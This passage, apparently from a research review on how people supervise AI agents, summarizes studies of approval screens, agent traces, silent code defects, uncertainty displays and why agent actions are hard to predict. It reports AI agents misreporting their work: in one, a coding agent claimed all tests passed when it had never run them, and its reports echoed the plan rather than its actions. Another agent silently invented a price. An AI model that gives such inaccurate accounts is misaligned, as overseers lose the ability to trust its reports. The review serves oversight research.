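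Both screens presented the same facts, so neither contained more answers. But the differences in results are uncertain. After adjustment for the type and length of the task, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen (95 percent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). Comprehension was 5.1 points higher (interval from 4.1 lower to 14.8 higher). Only the time saving, about five seconds per decision, had an interval that excluded zero.

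Some of the consequence screen's apparent benefit may come from caution rather than better judgment. The signal detection statistics used earlier for Mercado's experiment can separate the two. The ability to tell safe from unsafe requests (d′) rises only from about 1.6 with the log to 1.8 with the consequence screen, while the bias toward approval (c) shrinks from about −0.35 to −0.19. Added caution has a greater downside when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. They would approve two or three unsafe requests with the consequence screen and about three with the log, but they would refuse about 140 safe requests instead of 124.

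Adding information produced the larger drop in unsafe approvals, from 55.0 to 32.5 percent. However, the two simplest screens left out the user's instructions, which the volunteers had not written themselves. A real user would probably remember asking for totals only and might do better than the volunteers with those screens.

The consequence statement mainly supports comprehension (Level 2 SA), because it explains what the file is. It also contains a small forecast, that the auditor will receive the file, but this follows almost automatically from pressing the button. Hossain and colleagues say the design also supports projection, but they tested only comprehension. The single statement seemed too compressed for the most complicated cases. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

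Live monitoring requires people to follow an agent throughout its task, not only when it stops for approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves on websites with manipulative designs and watched the agent Operator do eight others. They approved its actions by letting the playback continue and disagreed by skipping. Hossain and colleagues summarize the result as a trade-off in which supervising the agent helped people avoid manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. Seeing the agent's actions supports perception (Level 1 SA), but a person's choice to skip is only indirect evidence of what they had noticed.

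### Checking work the agent has finished

Many agents leave a trace, a record of their steps with reasons and sometimes screenshots. A trace supports perception and comprehension of what the agent has already done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how well people find errors using traces. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and the agent used a web browser to answer questions. The researchers recorded whether participants judged the answers correctly, but did not measure their situation awareness.

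In the first study, people used the agent's existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. Newer agents may make fewer such errors, but an invented price in the middle of a long trace would be just as hard to notice.

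The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries were tested on different questions, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process easiest to follow, but the mistakes were in how the agent carried out individual steps.

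In the final study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this interface with the ordinary one. People judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. With the new interface, they took an average of 230 seconds when they caught an error, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one, although the interval for that effect included zero. They were also more confident when they missed an error, at 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

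The check marks may help to explain that confidence. The interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, so a mistake by the agent could appear as a completed check. People also liked seeing the assumptions, which fits the earlier suggestion that a stated assumption gives a supervisor something to check. But this study added assumptions, check marks and links together, so it can't show whether assumptions alone would help.

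Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where people's checking fails. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but had a silent defect. They warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. One program with a silent defect was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. A person could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

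| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without such targeted checks, for a total of 28 of 71. The gap between the third and fourth rows looks like a failure of comprehension, because in five tasks the evidence was available but the person did not realize what it meant. Most of the other failures happened earlier, when people reran an example that could not have exposed the defect or asked the agent to check its own code. The researchers inferred these stages from what people typed, tested and changed, not from SA questions. Even so, the stages show more about what a person failed to notice or understand than a final approval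 does.

People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 solutions in which they had missed or failed to fix the defect. The share of defects they fixed, however, ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. It may therefore be more useful to ask supervisors what they did than how sure they are.

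A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after code that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence that complacency returns quickly.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built websites either with an agent writing the code or by mostly writing it themselves, then answered questions about the code and extended it. According to the paper's subtitle, coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. This resembles the loss of comprehension in the 1995 navigation experiment. The questions were about the website's code, so they tested awareness of the task rather than of the agent.

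### Uncertainty about an answer, a step or a word

Uncertainty information helped people reject bad plans in Mercado's experiment, perhaps because it pointed to something they could check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed people a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the model's help, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word.

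None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy, which was 66 percent without them and between 62 and 65 percent with them. Showing uncertainty about single words made people agree with the model more often, on 73 percent of questions instead of 67. Showing uncertainty about reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers, and they searched the web less often, on 25 percent of questions instead of 34. They seem to have used the display instead of outside evidence.

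These results are some evidence against the idea that showing uncertainty helps whenever it identifies something to check. Marking a reasoning step as doubtful gives people something specific to check, yet they looked at fewer outside sources. They were more selective, however, and searched more often when the model was wrong than when it was right. This difference was not significant in the group that was shown no uncertainty. The accuracy of the information may matter as much as its specificity. The supporting information in Mercado's study was always accurate, whereas language models often express too much confidence in wrong answers.

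The three displays differed in the source of their uncertainty as well as in precision. The display of uncertainty about words used the probabilities the model assigned to them as it wrote, while the other two used the model's own statements of how sure it was. The model only answered questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising an agent that acts. Signs of uncertainty support comprehension of how far to rely on the model, but the researchers measured agreement, accuracy, checking and confidence rather than situation awareness.

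### Why projection is harder with software agents

None of these experiments tested whether people could predict what an agent would do or cause. Prediction is difficult partly because the consequences are open-ended. The Army's robot could forecast how a detour would affect a few resources, so designers could give each resource an icon. A single command from a software agent might delete a file, publish private data or change nothing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the action sequences of an agent built to be flexible. In the OpenClaw study, 8 of 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file when they expected only a reply. The effect was minor, but a designer might never have thought to include it in a forecast.

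Forecasts also go out of date when an agent changes its plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with logged actions in 2,646 real coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code after an agent departed from its plan, so departures were not a sign of poor work. But a supervisor who expects the agent to follow its plan will often be wrong about what it does next. Good projection would include knowing what makes the agent change its plan, such as a failed test.

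Another problem arises when the agent writes the forecast that the supervisor uses to judge it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its forecast will probably contain the same misunderstanding. For example, the invoice agent might mistakenly predict that the auditor will receive a summary. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a simulated household, much of the value of an agent's imagined outcomes came from restating what it already knew. The paper also warns that an agent that relies on its own optimistic simulations may attempt actions that cannot work.

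Agents' accounts of their past actions have a related weakness. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final report mentioned only about 9 percent of its actions. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although according to the log it had never run them. A supervisor who learns from such reports will form a poor mental model of the agent and make worse predictions later. Hossain and colleagues instead build their consequence statements from a separate record of the agent's actions.

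An accurate forecast of one action can miss harm that results from a series of actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined systems that predict an action's consequences before an agent carries it out, and found that safety violations could still occur later in the task after correct predictions about individual actions. In the invoice example, the forecast "this will copy the rows into a file on your computer" would be correct and reassuring, but the harm comes several steps later, when the agent attaches that file to an email.

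Projection is therefore hard to score for software agents. In the flight-task simulator of *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), experimenters could ask whether a fuel tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds, a question with a definite answer. A software agent's log records what it has done but not what it would have done next. Waiting to see what the agent does is an unreliable way to score a prediction, as it was with the drones of Xu and colleagues, and the same agent may act differently if it runs again.

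Running many copies of the task forward from a freeze, as suggested earlier for the supply robot, would show what could happen to files and test mailboxes, but not how an auditor or a professor would react. For now, researchers who study people running several agents at once may rely on ratings, as in *ParallelPilot* (2026), where users rated their agreement with the statement "At any moment, I knew what each agent was working on". People in the coding study were almost as confident about defects they had missed as about those they had fixed, so such ratings are weak evidence of whether a supervisor would foresee the next mistake.
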